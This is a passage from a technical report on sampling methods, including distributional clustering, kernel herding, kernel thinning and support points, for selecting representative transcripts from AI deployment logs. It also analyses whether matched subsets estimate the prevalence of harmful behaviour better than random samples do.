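The formal proof is weaker than it looks because it takes two limits in the opposite order from the one distributional clustering needs, and swapping limits can change the answer. *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) points out that Zador's theorem on the size of the error holds for every positive power *r*, although the textbook version covers only powers of 1 and above. So *r* can be as small as one likes. But the density result lets *n* grow to infinity at a fixed *r*, and only afterward can *r* shrink. Distributional clustering needs *r* to be at its limit already while *n* grows.

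Krishna and colleagues bridge the gap by assuming that the centres converge uniformly, meaning that they approach their limiting distribution at a common rate for all powers from zero up to some small positive number. At zero, the assumption amounts to the claim that the log criterion's centres converge to the data's distribution, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. As evidence that the assumption is mild, they cite work on exponential and power distributions, but that work covers only one-dimensional data. For embeddings, the case for the log criterion rests mostly on the informal argument. That argument is plausible, and much the same reasoning correctly predicts the exponent for k-means.

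### Centres that are transcripts

Under the log criterion, a centre placed exactly on a data point would have an infinitely good score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Krishna and colleagues add a tiny number to every distance to keep the score finite. They also prove the useful result that, if this number is small enough, the best centre of any cluster is one of its members.

They illustrate this with a cluster of points at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, adding 0.01 to each distance. A centre at 0.4 scores −6.45, where lower is better, while centres at 0.1 and 0.9 score −5.99 and −5.49. The cluster's average, 0.467, does worst at −4.36. This is attractive for an auditor because the chosen centre is a transcript they can read, so they don't have to look for the nearest one afterwards.

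Their first algorithm is Lloyd's, except that each cluster's new centre is the member with the smallest sum of log distances to the other members, instead of the average. Checking every member would be slow, so they consider only the 10% closest to the cluster's average. In the invented log, with 1,000 clusters of about 1,000 transcripts, choosing the new centres takes around 100 million distance calculations per round. Assigning the transcripts to their nearest centres takes a billion, so the new step adds relatively little computation.

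K-medoids, an older method, also restricts the centres to data points. Krishna and colleagues note that it distorts the data in the same way as k-means because it still uses squared distances.

Unlike smooth simulated data, logs contain many near-copies, because people send the same template with one word changed and automated accounts do so thousands of times. Two such transcripts might have embeddings only 0.001 apart, and the logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9. One near-copy then improves a candidate centre's score as much as bringing 65 other transcripts 10% closer. The algorithm would tend to choose transcripts that have near-copies over transcripts typical of their cluster, so a company would need to remove near-duplicates first but keep count of them for the weights.

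### With few centres, the distortion reverses

The results so far apply as *n* grows without limit. When Krishna and colleagues applied the log criterion to one-dimensional normal data with small numbers of centres, the centres crowded into the dense middle and left the tails too thin. They call this the small-*n* distortion. Moving a centre towards one distant point does little to improve the log criterion when it takes the centre further from many nearby points.

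K-means has the same problem. A single centre is best placed at the mean, so the centres have zero variance. For one-dimensional normal data with a variance of 1, the best two centres are 0.8 standard deviations either side of the mean, and their variance is 0.64. Three centres have a variance of almost exactly 1. With four or more, the centres are more spread out than the data, and their variance climbs towards 3 as centres are added.

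In one dimension the reversal ends almost immediately, but in many dimensions it can last for any number of centres an auditor could use. A grid with three positions along each axis needs 59,049 centres in 10 dimensions and about 3.5 billion in 20. K-means doesn't have to use a grid, but these numbers roughly indicate how many centres it would take for the limiting formula to apply.

*Sparse designs via quantization of the uniform measure on high-dimensional hypercubes* (Pronzato and Zhigljavsky, 2026) supports this for data spread evenly through a cube. Because *f* is constant there, Zador's result implies that the best centres are also spread evenly when *n* is very large. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky point out that in high dimension this takes "astronomically large values of *n*". With 1,024 centres in 30 dimensions, the best arrangement they found uses only corners of a smaller cube, about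 32% as wide. The variance of those centres along each axis is roughly 31% of the data's.

Normally distributed data behave similarly. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky's *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (2026) studies data that look the same in every direction from the mean, with centres drawn at random from a distribution that the designer chooses. Over a broad range of *n*, the best choice is to draw all the centres from the surface of a sphere with a suitable radius. *Non-asymptotic quantisation of spherically symmetric distributions* (2026) analyses this approach for normal data. *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (2022) covers the related problem of placing centres so that few points are far from every centre. It reports that the limiting formulas are poor approximations in high dimension, even with 100,000 centres.

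Krishna and colleagues try to remedy this by raising the power *r* again. A large *r* makes distant points count for more and pulls the centres outwards, which can offset the crowding. Their second algorithm, which keeps *r* fixed, also follows Lloyd's algorithm but finds each new centre by numerical optimisation, because the best centre is generally not the average when *r* isn't 2. The new centre is usually not a data point either.

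### Choosing the power with energy distance

To choose *r*, they need a score for how well a set of centres matches the data. They use the energy distance:

*E* = 2 × (average distance between a data point and a centre) − (average distance between two data points) − (average distance between two centres)

The averages run over all pairs, including each point paired with itself. If the centres have the same distribution as the data, all three averages are equal and *E* is zero. If the centres crowd in the middle, the average distance between them is too small, so the formula subtracts less and *E* rises. Energy distance is closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy that kernel herding keeps small.

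For the transcripts at 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the k-means centres at 2 and 10, the three averages are 4.25, 3.5 and 4, so *E* = 8.5 − 3.5 − 4 = 1. Giving the centres their proper weights of three quarters and one quarter reduces *E* to 0.25.

The full procedure first computes *E* using the log criterion. It then tries *r* = 1, 1.5, 2 and so on, stops as soon as *E* increases, and keeps the previous power. Each trial requires a complete clustering run, and Krishna and colleagues list faster tuning as future work.

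One test used 100,000 points from a 10-dimensional normal distribution and *n* = 100 centres, and the tuned power was 15. In the limit of many centres, a power of 15 would spread the centres too widely, giving them 2.5 times the variance of the data. With only 100 centres, however, matching the data required a power that high. In a similar test in nine dimensions, the tuned power fell towards zero as the number of centres grew, as the theory predicts.

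High powers make centres more sensitive to outliers. Under k-means, a transcript twice as far from the centre as another counts four times as much. At *r* = 15 it counts 32,768 times as much, so a single corrupted transcript at the edge of a cluster could largely determine where the cluster's centre goes.

### Does k-means over-represent the tails?

With 100 centres on one-dimensional data, k-means puts too many of them in the tails. This is the usual complaint about k-means, and Krishna and colleagues use it to motivate their method. But in their 10-dimensional example, k-means centres under-represented the tails by their own measure, so the repair raised the power from 2 to 15 instead of lowering it.

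An audit is much closer to the second case. With 1,000 centres and an intrinsic dimension of 11 or more, the centroids within any broad, roughly normal cloud of transcripts will probably lie too close to its middle. Prototypes should be less affected than centroids, because a real transcript keeps the peculiarities that averaging removes, but they are still the most central members of their clusters.

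K-means also favours varied groups over repetitive ones. This separate effect can persist with few centres, because placing centres in a wide group still removes more squared error. A list of k-means prototypes may therefore contain too much role-play and too little résumé help, while mostly showing the less unusual examples of each. An auditor who knows only the formula *f*^(*p*/(*p* + 2)) would expect the first problem but not the second. Whether a small, dangerous group gets a centre depends on its size, its density and its distance from other groups.

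### The experiments

Krishna and colleagues compared three ways of reducing a dataset: distributional clustering with a tuned power, k-means and random subsampling. They simulated normal, exponential and gamma data in two to eight dimensions. Each dataset was reduced to a hundredth of its size, with ten representative points per dimension, or 20 to 80 in total.

Distributional clustering had the lowest energy distance for every distribution and dimension, although k-means did about as well for normal data in five dimensions. The tuned powers were larger for normal data and rose with the dimension. They were smaller for the other distributions, where the log criterion was sometimes best. The gamma distribution in the tests (shape 1 and rate 1) is the exponential distribution, so the third set of tests only repeats the second with new random numbers.

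Their other experiment used 100 points to represent 100,000 daily weather records from Australia between 2007 and 2017, with four variables: wind speed, humidity, pressure and minimum temperature. Climate scientists sometimes need a small set of typical days because detailed simulations take a lot of computation, and the auditor's problem is similar. Across 100 random starting samples, distributional clustering had noticeably lower energy distances than k-means or the starting samples.

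Distributional clustering's win on energy distance is not surprising, because it chooses its power by energy distance and k-means is one of the options it tries. Krishna and colleagues therefore also report the Cramér statistic, which they did not use for tuning, and distributional clustering won on that too. This is better evidence, but the two scores are closely related. With the kernel Krishna and colleagues chose, the Cramér statistic is the squared MMD multiplied by a constant.

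A more serious gap is that both experiments gave the k-means centres equal weight. K-means already provides the cluster sizes, so weighting the centres by them takes no extra work. The experiments show that distributional clustering is better than k-means in its least favourable form, but not that it is better than k-means with weighted centres. In the four-transcript example, weighting the centres removed three quarters of the energy distance.

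Krishna and colleagues do not measure anything like a prevalence. A set of days that matches the overall distribution of the weather might still give a poor estimate of how often frost occurs. They also acknowledge that matching the joint distribution does not guarantee a match on each variable separately, which they describe as important for high-dimensional data.

### Text embeddings

Krishna and colleagues did not test distributional clustering on text, and no one seems to have published a test on text embeddings since. In the nearest work, Vo and colleagues had the opposite goal of flattening the distribution of their training data, so that common topics would no longer dominate. They note that powers above 2 would do this but take a lot of compute at scale, so they instead run k-means on the data, then on the resulting centres, and so on. Each round multiplies the exponent by *p*/(*p*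 + 2) again, and extra rounds of resampling flatten the distribution further.

They applied this to text as well as images. A language model trained on the flattened text answered 40.1% of the questions on a science test correctly, compared with 35.5% for one trained on the raw text. This shows that methods based on k-means can usefully change the mix of a large text collection. The result is evidence that they improve coverage, which suits an auditor mapping a system's uses, but it is not evidence that they preserve the data's original proportions.

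The missing test would be easy to run, since public chat collections such as WildChat exist and each transcript needs only one embedding. Judging by the simulations, the tuned power could well be far above 2 with 1,000 centres and 11 to 26 effective dimensions. The centres would then no longer be transcripts, so the auditor would have to replace each one with its nearest neighbour in the log. The tuning would have matched the distribution of the centres, but the neighbours the auditor reads could be distributed differently. A method that picks transcripts directly, as kernel herding can, avoids this replacement.

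## How do kernel herding and related methods choose a matched subset?

An auditor can't find the best matched subset by trying every one, because there are about 10^3,432 ways to pick 1,000 transcripts out of 1,000,000. *A Bayesian Approach to Low-Discrepancy Subset Selection* (2026) proves that finding the subset with the smallest maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Practical methods look for a good subset instead, and kernel herding is the simplest of them.

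### Measuring the match

A kernel *K*(*x*, *y*) scores how similar two transcripts are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

*K*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / (2ℓ²))

Two transcripts with identical embeddings score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between embeddings grows. The bandwidth ℓ controls how quickly it falls.

A kernel also maps each transcript to a point in a space called the feature space, where the inner product of two points equals their kernel score. For the Gaussian kernel this space has infinitely many dimensions, but the methods below need only the scores, so they don't have to compute positions in it.

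The mean embedding of the log is the average of its points in feature space. In practice it is a function that gives any transcript's average similarity to the *N* transcripts in the log:

*m*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

The kernel mean embedding carries much more information than the centroid, which is the average of the text embeddings. A log with half its embeddings at −1 and half at 1 has the same centroid as a log with all of them at 0. With a Gaussian kernel, two distributions have the same mean embedding only if they are identical, as Huszár and Duvenaud note in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature* (2012).

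The MMD is the distance in feature space between the mean embeddings of the log and the subset. Its square needs only three averages:

MMD² = (average similarity of two transcripts in the log) − 2 × (average similarity of a transcript in the log and one in the subset) + (average similarity of two transcripts in the subset)

The averages run over all pairs, as in the energy distance. *Unconstrained support points can leave a convex support* (2026) notes that this distance is proportional to squared MMD for a suitable kernel.

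*Low-Rank Thinning* (Carrell, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest gap between a function's average over the subset and its average over the log, among all functions that assign a number to each transcript and have size 1 or less. A function's size is large if it changes abruptly between similar embeddings. The paper also derives the average squared MMD of a random sample, which a matched subset has to beat. For *T* random transcripts, it is (1 − *a*)/*T*, where *a* is the average similarity of two transcripts in the log, if every transcript has similarity 1 to itself and the log is much larger than the sample.

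### The herding rule

Chen, Welling and Smola (2010), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, build the subset one point at a time. After *T* picks, the next is the transcript *x* with the highest value of

*m*(*x*) − (1/(*T* + 1)) Σₜ *K*(*x*, *x*ₜ)

where the sum runs over the transcripts already picked. The first term favours transcripts that resemble much of the log. The second penalises those that resemble earlier picks.

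Suppose a log contains three kinds of transcript, A, B and C, with shares of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Two transcripts have similarity 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The average similarity of an A transcript to the log is then 0.55, and the scores change as follows.

| Pick | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.330 | 0.120 | A |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.330 | 0.120 | B |
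| 3 | 0.217 | −0.003 | 0.120 | A |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.120 | C |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.130 | −0.080 | A |
| 6 | 0.050 | 0.163 | −0.047 | B |
| 7 | 0.121 | 0.044 | −0.023 | A |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.080 | −0.005 | B |
| 9 | 0.106 | −0.003 | 0.009 | A |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 | A |

The ten picks contain six As, three Bs and one C, which is as close to the true shares as ten transcripts can get. Their squared MMD is 0.0038, compared with an average of 0.057 for ten random transcripts. A random sample of ten would contain no Cs 28% of the time.

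More picks don't always improve the match, and here the tenth makes it worse. After nine picks, the counts are 5, 3 and 1, and the squared MMD is only 0.0001 because 5/9 happens to be very close to 0.55.

With a Gaussian kernel, the herding rule always chooses the transcript that gives the lowest MMD at that step. Teymur, Gorham and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimal Quantisation of Probability Measures Using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that with other kernels, herding can differ from minimising the MMD directly, and that direct minimisation has then tended to work better. Either rule can pick the same transcript twice unless the programmer forbids it.

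### How fast does the error fall?

In herding, multiplying a kind's score in the table by the pick number gives its shortfall, which is how many picks it is below its exact share. At the fourth pick, the shortfalls are 0.20 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.48 for C. The three shortfalls always add up to 1, so the largest is at least ⅓. Herding picks the kind with the largest shortfall, which lowers that shortfall by 1, so no shortfall ever falls below −⅔. Since the three add up to 1, none can rise above 2⅓. The number of As in the subset therefore stays within 2⅓ of its exact share, however many transcripts the auditor picks.

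Random sampling has no such limit. In a random sample of 1,000, the number of As typically differs from its exact share by about 16, and this gap grows with the square root of the sample size.

Chen, Welling and Smola prove a general version of this result. Under a condition on the data and the kernel, the MMD of *T* herded points is O(1/*T*), meaning at most some constant divided by *T*, compared with O(1/√*T*) for random points. In theory, 1,000 herded transcripts could match the log about as well as a million random ones, although they concede that in practice this is "a little optimistic".

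The condition is that the log's mean embedding lies inside the marginal polytope, with enough room for a small ball around it to fit inside too. The marginal polytope is the set of all weighted averages of the transcripts in feature space, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In the example, it is the triangle with corners A, B and C. When the condition holds, whatever direction the accumulated error takes, there is a transcript that shifts it back along that direction by at least a fixed amount. If the mean embedding lay on the edge of the polytope, there could be errors that no transcript corrects.

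Chen, Welling and Smola thought this condition was easy to meet. Bach, Lacoste-Julien and Obozinski (2012), in *On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms*, proved that it usually holds when the feature space is finite-dimensional but never holds for continuous kernels whose feature space is infinite-dimensional, such as the Gaussian kernel. Each transcript's point has a length of 1 spread over infinitely many perpendicular directions, so the polytope is extremely thin in most directions and no ball of any radius fits inside it.

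For a finite log, some ball does fit, because a million points span at most a million dimensions, but it is too small to give a useful bound. Chen, Welling and Smola say that their theory covers picking from a fixed dataset. With a Gaussian kernel and *N* distinct embeddings, however, the mean embedding lies no more than √2/*N* from the nearest face of the polytope, which limits the ball's radius *r*. Bach and colleagues give a version of the bound in which the MMD after *T* picks is at most 2/(*rT*). For the invented log, that bound is more than 1.4 million divided by *T*. With 1,000 picks it is about 1,400 at best, while an MMD with this kernel can never exceed 1.42.

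Without the condition, the proven rate for herding is O(1/√*T*), no better than random sampling. Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Kernel Thinning*, list this as the best known rate for bounded kernels with infinite-dimensional feature spaces, and *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) still relies on it.

Herding can perform much better in practice than its proven rate. Bach and colleagues saw it reach the fast rate on evenly spread data between 0 and 1, even though the kernel was infinite-dimensional, and *Acceleration of Frank-Wolfe Algorithms with Open-Loop Step-Sizes* (2022) later proved why for that one case. But Grünewälder (2022), in *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)*, constructed an infinite-dimensional example in which herding converges slowly. Nobody can tell from theory which example a deployment log resembles, but a company can find out by comparing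 the MMD of its herded subset with that of a few random subsets of the same size.

### Herding in experiments

Chen, Welling and Smola first simulated data from a mixture of 100 normal distributions in five dimensions. They used herded points and random points to estimate four quantities: the averages of the coordinates, their squares and their cubes, and the average sine of a point's distance from the origin. The herded points gave much smaller errors than the random points on all four, and their errors shrank at close to the 1/*T* rate.

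They then drew 100,000 random points from a five-dimensional mixture and herded from those points, which is closer to the auditor's situation. As herding picked more points, the error relative to the 100,000 kept falling, but the error relative to the underlying mixture levelled off because the 100,000 were themselves only a sample. Similarly, if an auditor wants to know about next month's traffic, matching this month's log more closely stops helping beyond some point.

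The other test had many more dimensions, using 100,000 plausible parameter settings for a spam filter with 57 input features. The aim was to reproduce the settings' average prediction with a small subset. Herding's error fell roughly as *T*^(−0.75), faster than with random selection but slower than the ideal rate. About 7,000 herded settings were enough to match the precision of the full 100,000. Around 20 herded settings classified emails as accurately as the full set, while random selection needed about 200.

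These gains are large, but a spam filter's predicted probability changes smoothly with its parameters, whereas a refusal can turn into compliance with hardly any change in the transcript's embedding.

### Other ways to match

**Greedy selection in batches.** Herding chooses each point without considering later picks, which can worsen the match. Teymur and colleagues demonstrated this by choosing 12 points from 1,000 that fell into three groups. When they chose one point at a time, the first three were near the centres of the groups, and the fourth made the match temporarily worse. Choosing four at a time avoided much of the problem, and choosing all 12 together gave the best match. But the number of combinations grows so quickly that joint selection is practical only if each step considers a small random batch of candidates.

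The squared MMD between *T* picks and the log is provably at most a constant times (1 + log *T*)/*T*. The constant is at least 1 for a Gaussian kernel, so for 1,000 picks the bound on the MMD is at least 0.09. A random sample of 1,000 has an MMD of about 0.03 or less. The bound therefore doesn't show that the method beats random sampling, and as with herding, the case for it rests on empirical results.

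Dwivedi and Mackey's kernel thinning algorithm repeatedly halves the full dataset. It takes the points two at a time and randomly assigns one to each half, favouring the assignment that keeps the two halves similar. It then picks the best of the resulting subsets and improves it by swapping in better points.

Kernel thinning reduces *N* points to √*N*, which for the invented log is exactly 1,000, the number the auditor can read. A random sample of this size has an MMD of order *N*^(−1/4), or about 0.03. Kernel thinning guarantees an MMD of order *N*^(−1/2), or 0.001, multiplied by logarithms and a factor that depends on the dimension. This is an advance on herding because the guarantee holds for Gaussian kernels, but the dimension-dependent factor can be very large. For embeddings near a smooth curved surface with *p* dimensions, Carrell and colleagues prove a bound on the squared MMD that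 contains (log *T*/*c*)^(5*p*/2), where *T* is the number of picks and *c* is an unknown constant. If *c* were 1, this factor would be about 10^23 for 1,000 picks in 11 dimensions.

Another theorem in *Low-Rank Thinning* is more useful to a company with a log because the company can measure whether its condition roughly holds. Thinning provably beats random selection if a few directions in feature space account for nearly all the variation in the kernel scores. The company can use a sample of transcripts to estimate how quickly the variation falls off across directions.

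Mak and Joseph (2016), in *Support points*, minimise the energy distance and let the points move freely, so the result is not a subset of the data. In their theory, the best possible support points beat the random rate by a factor that grows with (log *T*)^(1/(2*p*)). For *T* = 1,000 points in *p* = 11 dimensions, the improvement is only about 9%, and the algorithms may not find the best points.

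An auditor would again have to replace each support point with its nearest transcript, as *Sample selection from a given dataset to validate machine learning models* (2021) does with its data, and those transcripts could match the logs' distribution less closely than the support points did. *Unconstrained support points can leave a convex support* shows that support points can even fall outside the region the data occupy.

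*Stationary MMD Points* (Chen, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) also lets points move freely. Each point moves in whichever direction lowers the MMD, with some random noise to keep the points from getting stuck, until no small movement would reduce the MMD further. The points may not have the lowest possible MMD, but for any fixed smooth function, the error in its estimated average shrinks faster than the MMD does.

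In their tests on simulated data, computing 100 stationary points took about 20 seconds. Kernel thinning achieved similar accuracy after careful tuning but took more than 3,000 seconds, because it had to choose from 640,000 candidates. Stationary points also beat random samples in 10 and 50 dimensions. Their drawback for an auditor is that, like support points, they are not real transcripts, and the theory no longer applies once someone replaces them with real ones.

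### Equal or unequal weights

In the example with three kinds, a subset of one A, one B and one C has an MMD of zero if their weights are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Weights therefore make matching much easier. But the auditor would read only one A, and the behaviour in the others may differ even though the kernel treats all As as identical.

Huszár and Duvenaud derive the weights that minimise the MMD for any given set of points. In their illustration, eight weighted points matched a distribution as well as 20 herded points with equal weights. Finding the weights for *T* points takes about *T*³ steps, or a billion for 1,000 transcripts, which is a small computation for this problem.

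Optimal weights need not add up to 1, and some can be negative. One set of 100 weights in their paper summed to 0.93. Negative weights are hard to accept in an audit because finding harm in a transcript with a negative weight would lower the estimated rate of harm. Bach and colleagues allow only non-negative weights that sum to 1. In their experiments on data between 0 and 1, adding such weights after the selection always improved the match substantially. In some cases, random points with good weights matched better than herded points without them. An auditor who already has a random sample could try reweighting it before adopting a new selection method.

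Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Prototype Selection via Partial Optimal Transport with Submodular Guarantees*, argue for equal weights. They show that k-medoids in effect gives its prototypes very unequal weights, which people find hard to interpret. Their method, UniPROT, picks equally weighted prototypes and minimises the optimal transport distance instead of the MMD. This distance measures how far, on average, the prototypes' mass must move to match the data.

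UniPROT's exact greedy version guarantees at least 63% of the best possible similarity score, but the transport cost of the subset it chooses can still be several times the lowest possible. For example, if the largest possible cost is 1 and the best subset has a cost of 0.1, that subset's score is 0.9. The guarantee then allows a score of 0.57, which is a cost of 0.43. The faster version that Chanda and colleagues recommend has a weaker guarantee. In their image tests, UniPROT represented uncommon classes better than k-medoids did, but it chose from a pool with equal numbers of every class. An auditor has to choose from the skewed log itself.

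### What does matching a million transcripts cost?

Herding needs each transcript's average similarity to the whole log, which takes 10^12 kernel evaluations for 1,000,000 transcripts. With embeddings of 768 numbers, that is about 1.5 × 10^15 operations. A chip that sustains 10^14 operations a second would finish them in about 15 seconds, plus the time for exponentials and for moving data. Storing all the scores would take about four terabytes, so the program should add each score to a running total and discard it. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of transcripts, so a billion transcripts would take the same chip nearly six months.

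*Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) avoids the full computation by estimating the average similarities. The company could compare every transcript with a random reference sample of 100,000, which takes 10^11 evaluations. Herding then matches the reference sample instead of the log. The average MMD between the two is at most about 0.003, which is small compared with the 0.03 for a random sample of 1,000. A reference sample of 10,000 would need a tenth of the evaluations, but its own error of about 0.01 would cancel much of the possible gain.

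Another approach is to approximate the Gaussian kernel with random Fourier features, which turn each embedding into a list of, say, 2,000 numbers whose inner products are close to the kernel scores. The mean embedding is then the average of a million lists, so the program doesn't have to compare transcripts in pairs. Using small batches of candidates also reduces the computation. If the program considers only 100 random candidates for each of the 1,000 picks, it needs average similarities for 100,000 transcripts instead of a million.

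The picking itself is fast. After each pick, the program compares the new transcript with the whole log and updates the scores. For 1,000 picks, this takes 10^9 evaluations, the same number as one round of Lloyd's algorithm with 1,000 centres. *Breaking the Linear Iteration Cost Barrier for Some Well-known Conditional Gradient Methods* (2021) uses a search index so that each pick doesn't have to scan every transcript, but this would save little for so few picks.

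Kernel thinning doesn't have to compute average similarities if it uses only the halving step. A variant called Compress halves small pieces of the data first, joins the results and halves again. According to Carrell and colleagues, it takes about *T*² log *T* steps, which is around 10^7 for the invented log.

| Method | What it minimises | Are the points transcripts? | Pairwise operations for 1,000 points from 1,000,000 |
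|---|---|---|---|
| Herding, full log | MMD | Yes | 10^12 |
| Herding, reference sample of 100,000 | MMD to the reference sample | Yes | 10^11 |
| Kernel halving with Compress | MMD | Yes | about 10^7 |
| Support points | Energy distance | No | 10^9 per round |
| Stationary MMD points | MMD | No | 10^9 per step |
| UniPROT | Optimal transport distance | Yes | 10^15 or more |

The figure for support points follows from the complexity formula in *Density Regression with Conditional Support Points* (2022). The figure for stationary points assumes a comparison with the full log at every step, and Chen, Karvonen and colleagues ran 10,000 steps on their real datasets. Chanda and colleagues reduce UniPROT's computation on large datasets by considering only some candidates for each pick.

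Computing is therefore a minor obstacle for a log of this size, next to the roughly $450 that Clio's summaries would cost.

### Bandwidth and dimension

Whether a subset counts as a match depends on the bandwidth ℓ. If ℓ is extremely small, each transcript is similar only to itself, so all subsets of 1,000 distinct transcripts have the same MMD and herding's choice is arbitrary. If ℓ is extremely large, all the similarities are close to 1, and the MMD measures little more than the difference between the centroids of the log and the subset. For example, it would barely distinguish a log split evenly between −1 and 1 from one with every transcript at 0.

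A common compromise is the median heuristic, which sets ℓ to the median distance between two points. Teymur and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 random points. Suppose two transcripts on different topics typically have a cosine of 0.2, two on the same topic 0.6, and two near-copies 0.95. Most pairs are on different topics, so the median distance is about 1.26. With ℓ set to that distance, the kernel scores are 0.61, 0.78 and 0.97. With ℓ = 0.45, they are 0.02, 0.14 and 0.78. The larger bandwidth mostly matches broad topics, while the smaller one gives far more weight to close neighbours.

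*ICLHerd* (2026) uses herding to choose training data for language models that resembles a chosen set of good examples. Its kernel grows exponentially with the cosine similarity between embeddings, which for embeddings of length 1 is the Gaussian kernel multiplied by a constant. The paper warns that a very narrow kernel makes the selection cluster around individual target examples. An auditor has no chosen set of good examples to match, and no bandwidth is right for every behaviour.

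Choosing a matched subset is harder in high dimensions because distances tend to become alike. If every pair of different transcripts had the same similarity, all subsets of a given size would have the same MMD, and no method could beat random sampling. Real logs have more structure than that. In the example above, with the median heuristic, a subset that matched the topics' shares exactly but was drawn at random within topics would have an MMD about 25% lower than a random sample. Most of the remaining discrepancy comes from differences within topics, so herding has to find structure there to reduce the MMD further.

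Dwivedi and Mackey cite a lower bound from Phillips and Tai. For some datasets, no method can choose √*N* points with an MMD much below the smaller of √*p*/√*N* and N^(−1/4), where *p* is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, a subset of 1,000 from the invented log could have an MMD about one-seventh that of a random sample in 20 dimensions, but only about 12% lower in 768 dimensions. These are worst cases, but they are another reason to care about the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings.

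An MMD is also hard to interpret without the kernel's bandwidth. A company that reports an MMD of 0.01 may have matched its log closely, or it may have used such a wide kernel that any 1,000 transcripts would have scored 0.01. The auditor should ask for the average MMD of random subsets under the same kernel, and for both figures at several bandwidths.

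## Does a matched subset estimate harmful behaviour better than a random sample?

A low MMD means that a subset's embeddings are distributed like the log's. An auditor estimating the prevalence of harm also needs the subset to match the log's share of harmful transcripts, which nobody knows in advance. How much matching helps therefore depends on how well the embeddings predict whether a transcript is harmful.

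### Where matching works well

A matched subset draws transcripts from each region of the log roughly in proportion to the region's size. If nearby transcripts had nearly the same chance of being harmful, this would remove most of the chance error of a random sample, and the auditor could read fewer transcripts for the same precision.

*Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (Robertson, Price and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cadmium total for 155 sites on the floodplain of the river Meuse from samples of 20 sites. Sites with more copper always had a higher chance of selection. The typical error was 10.1% when selection used only copper, and 5.4% when the samples also had to match the whole area's distribution of coordinates, elevation, organic matter, lead and zinc. Halving an error by random selection alone usually takes four times as many readings.

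### The bound

Chen and colleagues state a general inequality behind such results. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if transcript *x* is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

|harmful share of the subset − harmful share of the log| ≤ ‖*h*‖ × MMD

Here ‖*h*‖, the norm of *h*, is the "size" from the definition of the MMD, and it is large for functions that change abruptly. This bound is called the Koksma–Hlawka inequality. In the proof, *h* corresponds to a vector in feature space, and *h*(*x*) is the inner product of that vector with the transcript's point. The error is therefore the inner product of *h* with the gap between the mean embeddings of the log and the subset. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the length of the gap is the MMD.

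With a kernel that scores identical transcripts as 1, the same rule means *h*(*x*) can't exceed ‖*h*‖. A harm function that reaches 1 anywhere therefore has a norm of at least 1, so the bound can't guarantee an error much below the MMD. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. To guarantee an error that small, a matched subset would need an MMD of about 0.003, a tenth of the random sample's MMD, even if the harm function were as smooth as possible.

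Harm is probably far from smooth. The distance in feature space between two transcripts with similarity *K* is √(2 − 2*K*), which is 0.014 when *K* is 0.9999. If only one of the two is harmful, *h* must change by 1 over that distance, so its norm is at least 1/0.014, or about 71. An MMD of 0.01 then allows an error of up to 0.7, or 70 percentage points. A hundred such pairs in well-separated parts of the log would raise the minimum norm to about 707 and the bound to 7, which is more than the largest possible error in a share, 1.

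A narrower kernel would reduce the norm, because it gives the two transcripts a lower similarity. But it would also make matching harder, since fewer transcripts would count as similar to anything in the subset.

The auditor can't measure the norm either. Labelling some transcripts shows how abruptly harm changes among them, which gives only a lower limit on the norm. The bound requires an upper limit, which the labels can't provide because harm could change more abruptly between transcripts the auditor hasn't read.

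The actual error may still be small. It reaches the bound only if *h* points in exactly the same direction as the mismatch between subset and log, which would be unlikely. To judge matching fairly, we need the typical error rather than the worst one.

### How much could matching gain?

Imagine dividing the log into small regions of similar embeddings. An ideal matched subset takes exactly the right share of transcripts from each region, and suppose that within a region its choice is as good as random. Matching then removes the part of the sampling variance that comes from differences between regions. For a behaviour with prevalence *p*, that part is

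(*r* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

where *r* is the average harm rate in the regions where the harmful transcripts lie. The table applies this to 1,000 readings at 1% prevalence.

| Harm rate around harmful transcripts (*r*) | Variance removed by ideal matching | Standard error, in percentage points | Random readings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no relation to the embedding) | 0% | 0.31 | 1,000 |
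| 5% | 4% | 0.31 | 1,042 |
| 25% | 24% | 0.27 | 1,320 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.22 | 1,980 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.16 | 3,960 |

Suppose reckless medical advice occurs only in conversations about health, which are a fifth of the log, and makes up 5% of those. Even if the embedding separates health conversations from the rest, perfect matching improves the estimate only as much as reading about 42 more transcripts per 1,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from which health conversations the auditor reads. Matching would halve the standard error only if the harm fell in regions of the embedding where three quarters of the transcripts were harmful.

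Matching works best for estimating quantities like the share of conversations about programming, where neighbouring transcripts nearly always fall in the same category. But a company can estimate that share from the embeddings of the whole log, without anyone reading a transcript.

Real matching also falls short of the ideal, especially in many dimensions. Robertson and colleagues drew matched samples of 50 from 1,000 points spread evenly through a cube. The samples' energy distance was 93% lower than that of simple random samples in two dimensions, 65% lower in ten and 56% lower in 20. Energy distance is comparable to a squared MMD, so the MMD in 20 dimensions was only about a third lower. The error in the coordinates' totals, however, was still 86% lower in 20 dimensions. If harm rose steadily along one direction of the embedding, matching could therefore help more than the overall MMD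 suggests.

### What topic summaries leave out

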